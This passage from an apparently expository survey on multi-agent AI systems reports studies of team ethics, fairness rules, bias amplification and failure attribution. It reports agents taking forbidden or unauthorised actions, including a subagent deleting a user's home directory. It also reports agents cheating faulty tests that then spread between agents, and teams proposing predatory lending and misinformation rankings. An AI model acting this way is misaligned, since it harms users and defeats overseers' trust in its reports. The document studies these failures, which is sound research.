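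Sun and colleagues also showed that the weakened handoff caused the forbidden action. They replayed 64 weakened handoffs through two agent set-ups, and the agents chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. The rate fell to zero when the researchers restored the full requirement to the same handoffs. The 85.2% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary teams break rules, because the researchers produced the handoffs under conditions that tended to weaken the requirement.

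Xu and colleagues describe a similar case outside the laboratory. In July 2026, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent with access to the whole file system, which the request had not authorised. Dividing the work among agents may have contributed, but a lone agent with the same access might have done the same damage, since OpenAI had warned two weeks earlier that the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could take destructive actions that a task didn't call for.

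### The consultancy and the software team

Shen and colleagues tested agents on tasks in which the profitable choice conflicts with the ethical one. Most of their results come from Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. They gave each task to one copy of the model and to a team of copies, so that only the organisation differed. None of the agents learned from a reward during the tasks, so credit assignment cannot explain the results.

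Ten of the 12 tasks were requests to the consultancy from fictional clients, each based on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. The team's managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent was given the same list of roles and told to simulate the discussion, so that role-play alone wouldn't explain any difference between its results and the team's.

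Seven language models from different developers graded the proposals from 1 to 7, and the researchers rescaled the average to between 0 and 1. The business score covered qualities including originality, practicality, savings and speed. The ethics score used eight questions about subjects including discrimination, personal safety and privacy, adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude. The ethics score therefore measures how well the proposals follow Anthropic's own standard, which is narrower than whether they are ethical.

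In one task, a bank wanted higher profits from consumer loans and pointed out that poorer households and some minority communities brought in the most revenue. A single agent refused to target them and suggested products to improve customers' finances. A team of agents proposed finding customers through low-income postal areas, steering them into repeated refinancing and preparing documents to defend the scheme to regulators. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The scenario was based on Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle a discrimination case.

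Refusals receive nearly full marks for ethics, but they account for only about a fifth of the single agents' lead. On the 1-to-7 scale, single agents led by 2.92 points across the ten tasks, and by 2.27 after the researchers removed every refusal.

Language models might also give higher scores to cautious wording, so the researchers had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them. The raters had to ignore tone and judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. The model graders had given the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, so people also rated the teams' proposals lower, but by a smaller margin. The raters were crowdworkers with no special training in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal, so the researchers could not measure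 how closely raters agreed.

The agents' messages suggest how the gap arose. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those doing web searches or financial projections mostly ignored them and sometimes dropped the objectors from later emails. Other agents added a caveat to an unethical plan and passed it on. Shen and colleagues compare this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group assumes someone else will deal with a problem.

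Across 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents, the layout of the organisation had only slight effects on the scores. The scores depended more on how many of the agents had instructions to ignore ethics.

### News and false news

The other two tasks went to a software team in which a project manager divided the work among programmers, who had to approve one another's code. One task was to build a program that recommends 50 news articles. The researchers gave false articles more views on average, so a program that selected articles by views would tend to recommend them. They measured success by total views and harm by the share of recommendations that were false. The written request was for at least 5 million views and less than 5% misinformation.

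In one pair of runs, the single agent wrote a formula that lowered the rank of dubious articles. Its list drew 2.7 million views, and 20% of it was false. In the team run, one agent promised in its documentation to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that put the articles most likely to be false at the top. The team's list drew 4.1 million views, and 88% of it was false. That code would have made sense for choosing articles for moderators to check, so the agents may have misunderstood each other rather than decided to chase views. In a different run, an agent did devise a strategy that maximised misinformation, and another agent approved it despite having a more balanced method of its own.

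The single agent's 20% was already four times the limit, so the conflict between views and accuracy caused some harm even without a team. The rest of the gap appeared when the work was divided among several agents.

### The sepsis task

In the second software task, the agents had to write a program that selected which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and which to discharge. The program had to keep both the average cost and the number of missed cases low. The agents received summaries based on real hospital data, adjusted so that a quarter of the patients had sepsis. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The business score depended on the average cost, and the ethics score on the percentage of sepsis cases missed.

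Simple arithmetic shows why the two pull apart. Take 100 patients, 25 of them with sepsis, and count the cost of a discharge as 1. A program that treats everyone misses nobody and costs 8 per patient. One that discharges everyone costs 1 per patient and misses all 25. A perfect program treats exactly the 25 who need it, at an average cost of

(25 × 8 + 75 × 1) / 100 = 2.75.

If that program now wrongly discharges five of the 25, the average cost drops to 2.40. Sending home a patient with sepsis lowers the cost as much as sparing a healthy patient an unnecessary treatment. Only the count of missed cases distinguishes the two, and that count has no effect if the agent making the decision doesn't take it into account.

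Shen and colleagues ran the task 50 times with single agents and 50 times with teams. The single agents most often had a language model judge each patient without showing it any worked examples, and they tended to prioritize avoiding missed cases. The teams tried a wider range of methods. Teams produced most of the cheapest programs, and those programs missed the most cases. On average, teams scored 0.163 higher than single agents on business and 0.154 lower on ethics.

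However, the two sets of results overlapped, and some teams combined a high ethics score with a moderate cost, which a hospital might well prefer to treating nearly everyone. The ethics score is also incomplete, because a program that treats every patient gets full marks even though needless treatment can cause side effects and occupy beds that others need.

### Does a newer model close the gap?

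Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had specifically tested for safety when acting as an agent. A newer model might make teams and single agents more ethical by the same amount, leaving the gap between them as it was, or it might help teams in particular. To separate these possibilities, the researchers fitted the equation

score = baseline + β₁ · team + β₂ · new + β₃ · (team × new).

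Here "team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "new" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The gap between teams and single agents is β₁ with the old model and β₁ + β₃ with the new one. For a single agent, the difference between the new model and the old one is β₂. If β₃ is zero, the gap is the same with both models, and if β₃ equals −β₁, there is no gap with the new model.

| Team score minus single-agent score | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
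|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

The ethics gap between single agents and teams almost closed for the consultancy and for sepsis, and the teams also lost most of their business advantage. For news, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of both single agents and teams by about 0.21, so the gap did not change.

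The sepsis result deserves some caution because Shen and colleagues also report two findings that are hard to reconcile with an average gap of only 0.007. Single agents running Opus 4.5 clustered near a perfect ethics score, while teams using their most common method scored between 0.8 and 0.97. Ethics scores also still fell as teams grew from one agent to eight.

OpenAI's models mostly didn't show this gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and in teams. GPT-5-mini teams often did worse than single agents on business because their agents failed to send emails in the right format. Claude's constitution may be an unfair standard for these models, so the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's published rules. Differences then appeared in only some tasks, including the bank loans. This test is also uncertain because outsiders don't know how closely OpenAI trained these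 models to follow the rules.

Shen and colleagues titled an earlier abstract *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, but have since changed "are" to "can be". The new wording fits their evidence better, because they studied two kinds of organisation and chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict. They acknowledge that other designs might make teams more ethical than single agents.

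Strange Loop Canon's blog post *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* reports a similar result from a small simulation, in which five agents with separate jobs at a fictional service company handled a customer's outage. Each agent passed on only the details relevant to its own job, until the billing record wrongly showed that no compensation was due. The agents kept to this account even after all five had received the decisive evidence, whereas a single agent given the same scenario got it right. The effect didn't appear in several other set-ups listed in the post, so the example shows that such a failure is possible but not that it is common.

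### Cheating that spreads

A shared record can spread bad ideas as easily as good ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested this with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty visible test that every correct program failed. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing, or by stopping to report the fault. It could also cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions expressly forbade.

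Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they couldn't have copied one another. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who worked in a team with an empty record and weren't given it. The first-round cheating therefore came mainly from using visible tests as a proxy, and did not depend on working in a team.

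Agents were more likely to cheat when they could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Of those agents, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a more controlled experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

Agents seem to have treated acceptance partly as permission, since they often cited it in their written reasoning. But they could also find a working method in the record. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats, about a third, still cheated.

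Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried an "accepted" label. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These groups may have differed in other ways, so the experiments that changed one feature of the record at a time are stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating. Warnings from honest agents kept the share of cheaters to 12% after three rounds.

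Cheating didn't always carry over to the next problem. In the same conversation, agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work.

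### Will better models solve the problem?

These problems may be temporary. If teams misbehave because their members do, they should improve as developers train more reliable models. Some of the evidence supports this. Opus 4.5 nearly closed two of the three gaps that Shen and colleagues measured. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

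But a good record in one experiment may not carry over to another. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues gave models a teammate's cheating code as a reference. In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the trick in about 85% of its submissions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never did. In Vaid's tests, the OpenAI models copied and the Claude model refused. The two studies used different model versions and different kinds of cheat, so neither result establishes which developer's agents are safer in a team.

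The reply also assumes that the relevant rule reaches the agent that needs it, and even a perfectly obedient agent can't follow an instruction it never receives. In Xu and colleagues' tests, teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol agents looked very safe, taking reserved actions in about 1% of tasks even under supervisors. Yet the user's rule got lost or weakened in 44.7% of those teams' runs overall. Reserved actions were rare because the agents tended not to do things nobody had asked for.

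That restraint disappeared when a Sol agent led cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano agents, an attractive arrangement for anyone trying to save money. Under supervisors, the mixed teams took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with about 9% for all-Nano teams. The combination was worse than either model on its own, which testing Sol alone would not have revealed.

Developers could train lead agents to pass on every constraint, which would improve the individual model. But greater ability hasn't made lead agents do this so far, since the weaker Nano lost the rule in only 1.2% of runs when it led its own teams. Anthropic also concludes that aligning each agent separately isn't enough to make a group coordinate.

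Xu and colleagues got better results in their tests by changing the organisation. They added a separate component that checked every pending action against the user's original request. This reduced unauthorised actions for every combination of models and lowered the share of completed tasks by only 1.6 percentage points. When they instead had the agents pass the permissions down the chain, unauthorised actions stopped, but the agents tightened the permissions so much that completion fell by as much as 36 points.

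## Fairness between agents and between the people they affect

Average travel time is the same no matter which drivers get the short trips. At the optimum on Pigou's two roads, half the drivers take 30 minutes and the other half take 60. Taking turns on the faster road would even out drivers' times without raising the average, as long as someone organises the turns and everyone drives often enough.

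Turn-taking concerns fairness between agents, meaning how they share rewards or burdens. It doesn't guarantee fairness between the people they affect. Cars that take turns using the wide road still put all the danger on the children at the school there, and the members of a price cartel can divide their profits equally while their customers overpay.

### Sum, product or minimum

Suppose agents run a city's traffic lights and can follow one of three plans. The plans differ in how many minutes per trip they save drivers in the northern and southern districts. A different plan ranks first under each of three common rules for comparing outcomes.

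| Minutes saved (north, south) | Sum | Nash product | Smallest benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | **12** | 20 | 2 |
| (7, 4) | 11 | **28** | 4 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 25 | **5** |

The sum counts every minute equally, regardless of who gets it. The Nash product multiplies the benefits, so it responds to proportional changes. Moving from (10, 2) to (7, 4) cuts the north's benefit by 30% and doubles the south's, which raises the product. Moving on to (5, 5) cuts the north's benefit by 29% and raises the south's by only 25%, which lowers the product. The max-min rule chooses the plan whose smallest benefit is largest.

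An advantage of the Nash product is that it picks the same plan however the planner weighs one district's minutes against the other's. If a minute in the south counts double, all three products double and (7, 4) still wins. But max-min switches from (5, 5) to (7, 4), and those two plans tie on the sum. A drawback of the Nash product is that it drops to zero if either district gets nothing, however much the other gains.

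Max-min has a different weakness, which is that it ignores gains to anyone other than the worst-off. In Pigou's road example, the slowest trip takes 60 minutes at both the equilibrium and the optimum, so the two outcomes tie under max-min, even though half the drivers save 30 minutes at the optimum. A common fix is to break ties by comparing the next worst-off.

Planners can also compromise between maximising the sum and max-min. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a generalised Gini rule, which adds up the benefits but gives more weight to those who have less. In the district example, (10, 2) wins if the worse-off district gets less than 60% of the weight, (7, 4) wins between 60% and 67%, and (5, 5) wins above that. People who prefer different plans may therefore differ by only a few percentage points in the weight they would give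 the worse-off district.

In *The Price of Fairness* (2011), Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis measure what a fair rule costs as a share of the largest possible total:

price of fairness = (largest total − total under the fair rule) / largest total.

The largest total saving here is 12 minutes. Maximizing the Nash product reduces it by 1 minute, a price of fairness of about 8%, and max-min reduces it by 2 minutes, or about 17%. A planner accepts this loss deliberately, whereas the price of anarchy measures a loss that nobody chose. The percentage leaves out what the loss achieves: choosing (7, 4) over (10, 2) reduces the total by 1 minute but doubles the south's saving from 2 minutes to 4.

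### Does it matter whether machines get equal shares?

One objection is that fairness between machines has no moral weight in itself. Nobody wrongs a warehouse robot by giving it more boxes to carry than the robot beside it. If one company owns both, an even split matters only when it reduces wear or gets the boxes out sooner.

The objection is right about the robots, but many agents act for people. If a navigation agent always gets the slow road, its passenger arrives late. Treating such agents equally matters because it is a way of treating the people they act for equally.

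This reply works only as far as an agent's reward tracks what a person gets, and it fails when some people have more agents than others. Suppose a supermarket chain has nine agents, a corner shop has one, and the ten agents share ten delivery slots equally. The chain gets nine slots and the shop gets one, while people without an agent get none. In such cases, fairness should be judged by comparing what people get, rather than what agents get.

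### Human and autonomous drivers

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, adapt three definitions from research on biased algorithms. They start from a protected attribute, a characteristic that should not reduce an agent's expected reward. Their example is a city where humans drive some cars and AI drives the others. The AI cars analyse live traffic data and coordinate with one another, which gives them an advantage, so the protected attribute is having a human driver. (The section on route choice covers measured effects on human drivers.) The definitions are:

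- **Demographic parity:** human-driven and autonomous cars have the same expected reward.
- **Conditional statistical parity:** they have the same expected reward among cars that share a legitimate factor, such as a similar top speed.
- **Counterfactual fairness:** a car's expected reward would stay the same if its driver changed from human to AI, or the reverse, and nothing else did.

Conditional parity and demographic parity can conflict when the groups differ in the legitimate factor. Suppose old cars take 60 minutes to cross the city and new ones take 40, regardless of who or what drives them. Suppose also that 80 of 100 human-driven cars are old, compared with 20 of 100 autonomous cars. Conditional parity holds, because cars of the same age take equally long. But human drivers average 56 minutes and autonomous cars average 44, so demographic parity fails by 12 minutes.

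The city could close the gap with a special lane that shortens every human-driven car's trip by 6 minutes and lengthens every autonomous car's trip by 6. Both groups would then average 50 minutes. But a new car would take 34 minutes if human-driven and 46 if autonomous, which violates conditional parity. No arrangement can achieve both equal averages and conditional parity while old cars remain slower and human drivers own more of them.

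The choice depends on whether a car's age is a legitimate reason for a slower trip. If human drivers have old cars because they can't afford new ones, conditional parity hides a disadvantage. If they prefer old cars, the special lane disadvantages other people's passengers to accommodate that preference.

The conflict arises when demographic parity compares group averages, as it usually does. But La Malfa and colleagues' formal version compares only agents that are alike in every other attribute, so the original 12-minute gap would not violate it. Their counterfactual test changes the driver label but not how the car chooses routes, so it also would not detect an advantage that comes from better route planning, which is the advantage that motivates their example.

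### Training agents to share

Agents that learn to maximise a total reward have no incentive to divide it evenly, so researchers have tried to build fairness into training. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts these attempts into three kinds: changing the agents' rewards, imposing fairness as a constraint, and replacing the total with a welfare rule.

An influential reward change subtracts a penalty for inequality. In the version that *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) sets out, agent i in a group of N receives

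rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over all the other agents j. The α term penalises being behind and the β term penalises being ahead. Take two agents with rewards of 10 and 2, and set α to 5 and β to 0.05. The richer agent's reward falls only to 9.6, while the poorer one's falls to −38. These settings give the poorer agent a strong incentive to catch up and the richer one almost none to hold back.

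Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, used a different reward that combines efficiency and equality:

(ū/c) / (0.1 + |uᵢ/ū − 1|).

Here uᵢ is the agent's own average reward so far, ū is the group's average, and c is the largest reward available in one step. The reward is divided by 0.1 for an agent exactly at the group average and by 0.6 for one that is 50% above or below it, which makes the second agent's reward one sixth as large. The agents had trouble learning both aims at once, so Jiang and Lu gave each agent several ways of behaving, one of them purely selfish, and a controller that learned when to switch between them.

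In one test, four agents shared a resource that only one could use at a time. Selfish agents kept it in use 96% of the time, but some never got it. Jiang and Lu measured inequality by the coefficient of variation, which here runs from 0 for equal shares to 2 when one agent takes everything. Their method cut inequality from 1.57 to 0.17, while use of the resource fell to 90%. The inequality penalty described above lowered use to 72% and cut inequality only to 0.69.

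Fairness did not reduce total output in two other tests. In a game where agents that ate more grew larger and faster, ten selfish agents ate 791 items in total. The most successful ate 202 and the least successful ate 1. Agents trained with the fair reward ate 830, and each ate between 79 and 94. The rise in the total is within the variation between runs, but the change in the shares is far larger than that variation. In a simulated factory, five agents each made a different part of one product, so output depended on the slowest. The fair agents assembled 48 products and the selfish ones 19. The price of fairness, strictly defined, is measured against the largest possible total, so it can't be negative. The fair agents could outproduce the selfish ones because the selfish ones had fallen well short of that total.

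In later experiments with disadvantaged agents, making outcomes fairer reduced rewards much more. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a berry-harvesting game in which half the agents could move only every second turn. It added a training penalty for gaps between slow and fast agents in both received and expected rewards. The penalty reduced the gap by up to 50–60%. But in the policy that did best on demographic parity, the fast agents lost 56% of their reward and the slow agents lost 53%.

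La Malfa and colleagues present this as a sacrifice that both groups share. A less generous reading is that the method narrowed the gap mostly by lowering everyone's rewards. The gap is a difference between rewards, so halving every reward would halve it without any redistribution. The original outcome would score higher on the sum, the Nash product and max-min if each group's average counts as its benefit. Some policies avoided this problem. One trained for counterfactual fairness raised the fast agents' reward by 5% and the slow agents' by 18%, although it scored worse on fairness than the policies that lowered rewards.

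Constraints can also control the trade-off between fairness and task performance. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) requires cooperating agents to have similar workloads and adjusts the weight on that requirement during training, so designers don't have to set a penalty by hand. It reports that the agents maintained their task performance.

Welfare rules make the intended trade-off explicit. The α-fair family adds up u^(1 − α)/(1 − α) over everyone's benefit u. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary sum, values approaching 1 give the same ranking as the Nash product, and the rule approaches max-min as α grows. For the two districts, α = 2 still selects (7, 4), while α = 3 selects (5, 5). *The Optimization Trilemma* (2026) notes earlier findings that pursuing the Nash product can make agents take longer during training to settle on a way of behaving.

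Standard training adds up rewards calculated at each step, so it can miss fairness that appears only over time. Suppose two agents take turns using a machine, with benefits of (10, 0) on Monday and (0, 10) on Tuesday. The Nash product, which multiplies the agents' benefits together, is zero on each day, so a training reward that adds the daily products gives turn-taking a total of zero. Over both days, each agent receives 10, and the product of their totals is 100. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a single reward may be unable to express fair outcomes for several people. They also object that combining everything into one number leaves engineers to make trade-offs that the people responsible for the decision should make. They would rather show those people a range of policies and let them choose.

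### When one agent's bias feeds the next

A single system can be unfair on its own, like the racially biased care-management algorithm described in the healthcare sections. A chain of agents can make a small bias larger. Suppose an agent favours one of two equally qualified candidates by 55 to 45 and passes its assessment to a second agent with the same bias. If the second agent treats that assessment as independent evidence and adds its own bias, the odds multiply. After four such agents, the same bias has been counted four times and the odds are (55/45)⁴, or about 69 to 31.

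*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) looked for this effect in 70 decisions, such as who should get a visa or an organ transplant. Each offered three candidates who differed in age, gender and race. An agent divided 100% among the candidates, gave its reasons and passed both on. The researchers measured bias by how uneven the split was, using a Gini coefficient that is 0 for equal shares, 0.27 for a 60/20/20 split and 0.40 for 70/20/10.

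In densely connected networks, four rounds raised this score to 2.04 times the first agent's level with GPT-4o-mini, 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1, and 1.44 times with a mix of the two. Assigning the agents professions, such as doctor or lawyer, didn't stop the increase in simpler chains, and an agent assigned to criticise earlier answers reduced it only briefly.

The models in most of these tests are now old, but Li and colleagues also give an example with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its agents split a visa decision evenly until the researchers added a sentence saying that young people are often behind innovative achievements. The first agent then favoured the youngest candidate, and the others strengthened that preference.

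Agents in these tests were told to consider age, race and gender, which encourages the behaviour scored as bias. An uneven split also isn't always unfair, since age can be relevant to a transplant decision. And because the results are compared with the first agent's answer, they don't separate the effect of using several agents from the effect of going over a question several times. A single agent rereading its own reasons might change its answers in the same way.

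Stubborn agents can also shift a group's opinions through repetition. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) had 50 agents running Llama 3.2 discuss political questions for ten rounds, with opinions scored from −2 to 2. When ten agents always held the strongest position in favour of AI regulation, the others moved towards it by an average of 1.49 points, compared with 0.02 when no agent's opinion was fixed. On vaccines, immigration and climate, the agents moved by 0.66 to 0.78 points even without a stubborn minority. The experiment measured the agents' opinions and how similar their written reasons became to those of the stubborn agents, but these measures don't show how the agents would treat immigrants.

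In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents predict which of 395 students would pass a maths course, and covertly instructed some of the agents to favour female students in borderline cases. They measured bias by adding the fall in female students' predicted failure rate to the rise in male students' predicted failure rate. One set-up had an agent that explained patterns in the data, a predictor, and a judge that settled disagreements between the predictor and a conventional statistical model.

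With Gemini 3, biasing the explainer, the predictor or the judge alone produced scores of 0.103, 0.077 and 0.008, which add up to 0.188. Biasing all three together produced 0.366. The design of the check partly explains the difference. A fair judge can overrule a biased predictor, and a biased judge has little to decide when the predictor and the statistical model agree. When the predictor and the judge are both biased, more cases reach a judge that shares the predictor's bias.

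Wu and colleagues conclude that groups amplify bias beyond the sum of their parts, but in this set-up that was true of only two of the five models, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4. A single Gemini 3 agent with the biased instruction and no checks scored 0.387, about the same as the whole group, so the instruction would have caused the harm without any interaction. The group failed because its safeguard, which worked well against one biased agent, stopped working when all of them were biased.

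Discussion can also reduce bias. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, formed 20 groups of three different language models and had them debate whether a person earned over $50,000 or was a credit risk. They compared the groups' errors for men and women with those of each model alone. At the median, the gender gap shrank on five of the six measures. In rare cases a gap grew as much as tenfold, though a gap that starts near zero can still be small after growing that much.

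The members' scores did not reliably predict the group's. In one group, the three models had accuracy gaps between men and women of 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points when tested alone, and a gap of more than 13 points together. Another group had a smaller gap than any of its members. The income test used only 488 profiles, so a change of two points can come from fewer than ten people and may be chance. Even so, a lender that tested the first group's three models separately would have had no warning of the larger gap.

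## Transparency and accountability when many agents contribute to a harm

Suppose a lender has three language models discuss each loan application, and together they wrongly reject a woman's application. She will want to know why, and want someone to reverse the decision. Transparency means that others can find out what the agents optimise and why they acted as they did. Accountability means that someone must answer for the result and can be made to correct it.

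Transparency and accountability can exist without each other. If every navigation company published its software, the commuters on Pigou's narrow road would know why they were stuck, but nobody would owe them anything. A delivery firm might pay for whatever its robots break without investigating why. A shopkeeper whose window they smashed would get her money, but the robots might do the same next week.

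The effects of transparency also depend on who can see the information. In Anthropic's market experiment, sellers used the public listings board to match one another's prices. A regulator may need records that competitors shouldn't see. What agents tell each other can also differ from their actual reasons, as when the Rust agent proposed a contest that it expected to win. And a company may withhold some of what it knows from a regulator, as Cruise did after one of its robotaxis injured a pedestrian.

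### Why a complete log may not show the cause

When a group of agents fails, the failure often becomes visible only after the step where it began, so the cause can be hard to find even in a complete record. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had to count the films appearing in two rankings. At step 12, a browsing agent fetched a table with the right information. At step 16, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, and used the film just below it instead. At step 19, the group answered five, when the correct count was six. A reader who starts from the wrong answer has to work back through several steps that only repeat the mistake.

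Many logs also leave out what an agent was responding to, because they record only what each agent wrote. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failures logged this way and concluded that in at least 21% of them a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause. They then collected 220 failures with each agent's inputs included and had an AI system look for the faulty step. Giving the system the full record instead of only the outputs raised its success rate from 17% to 30%, but it still picked the wrong step in most cases.

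Identifying the cause of a harm from a log is difficult partly because causation depends on what would have happened otherwise, which the log doesn't record. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest. Anyone applying this definition to a log has to imagine the corrected run, because the log contains only the original one.

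Analysts who agree on every fact in a complete log could still disagree about what caused a failure, because they can attribute it in different ways. Suppose one agent copies down a wrong price, another later uses a wrong exchange rate, and either mistake alone would have ruined the answer. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, correct one step and let the rest of the run unfold. Whichever mistake they correct, the other remains, so neither counts as decisive. Zhang and colleagues also adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness", which repairs the exchange rate along with the price, so they attribute the whole failure to the agent that copied the price. Chen and colleagues add a rule that if a later agent is responsible for checking and misses an error it should have caught, the failure is attributed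 to the checker.

When Chen and colleagues allowed the system to be run again from a suspect step, accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%. A second run is not conclusive, because language models don't respond the same way every time. If a group of agents succeeds at a task in 40% of attempts anyway, changing an irrelevant step will appear to fix the failure 40% of the time.

Human experts often disagree about which steps caused a multi-agent system to fail. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experienced engineers independently read 289 logs and marked every step that helped cause the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and only one engineer marked 56.1% of them. Some of this disagreement must come from how strict each engineer was, but some comes from different ideas of what the agents should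 have done, such as whether they should have searched the web before writing code.

In and colleagues conclude that earlier tests understate how well language models do this work, because those tests accept only one answer. This criticism is reasonable, but their own results are modest. On logs from a hand-built system, the best model scored 0.44 for matching the engineers' ranking of steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and random guessing scores 0.13.

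Some harms occur without any agent making a mistake. A full record of the morning traffic on Pigou's roads would show that each of the 1,000 cars correctly chose a route no slower than the alternative. Changing any one car's choice would leave the congestion almost unchanged.

### How often software finds the faulty step

Zhang and colleagues' collection, Who&When, contains the 184 failures that Chen and colleagues later re-examined. The failures come from 127 groups of agents that failed to answer practical questions. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels, and they discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

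Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once, and the right step in 14.2% of cases when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it noticed. No single method achieved both results. On the shorter logs, reading everything at once identified the right step less often than guessing would have. On the longest logs, all the methods scored close to zero.

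Later methods do much better by working out which steps used information from which others. Deng and colleagues' program maps these dependencies, follows them forwards and backwards from suspicious steps, and then assesses whether correcting each suspicious step would have saved the task. With GLM-5.2, it found the right step in 52.7% of the same 184 failures. The same model got only 17.9% when it just read the whole log, so most of the improvement came from the method.

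| Work | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 from Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | 58 of these, from a hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | the other 126, from automatically built systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | all 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 with full records and re-running | 66.7% | 33.3% |

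Methods have scored far higher, but only on errors that researchers planted. *Who&When Pro* consists of 12,326 runs that originally succeeded (*ReCast*, 2026). Researchers inserted an error into each and kept the runs that then failed, so they knew the cause of each failure. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program on patterns of words and letters in such logs. It found the planted step in 90.9% of 6,257 runs. The same method found the faulty step in 27.1% of the failures in Chen and colleagues' collection, which agents had produced without planted errors.

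Some of that gap reflects the length of the runs, since those with planted errors have about 6 steps to choose from on average and the natural ones about 27. But planted errors may also look different from real ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports cues that give away the planted errors in Who&When Pro. On another collection, it found that a simple classifier matched GPT-4.1 overall only because better results on planted errors offset worse results on natural ones.

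A method that is right about half the time is useful to an engineer. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system caused the most failures overall, so a developer could use them to decide where to start. But they would be a poor basis for deciding which of two companies must pay for a particular accident.

### Many hands and missing hands

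The problem of many hands arises when a group is clearly responsible for an outcome but it is hard to say how responsible each member is. The political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced the term in 1980, writing about public officials. With AI agents, the group includes the company that trained the model, the one that built tools for it, the organisation that deployed it and the person who gave the instructions. Each can truthfully say that their own part would have been harmless without the others.

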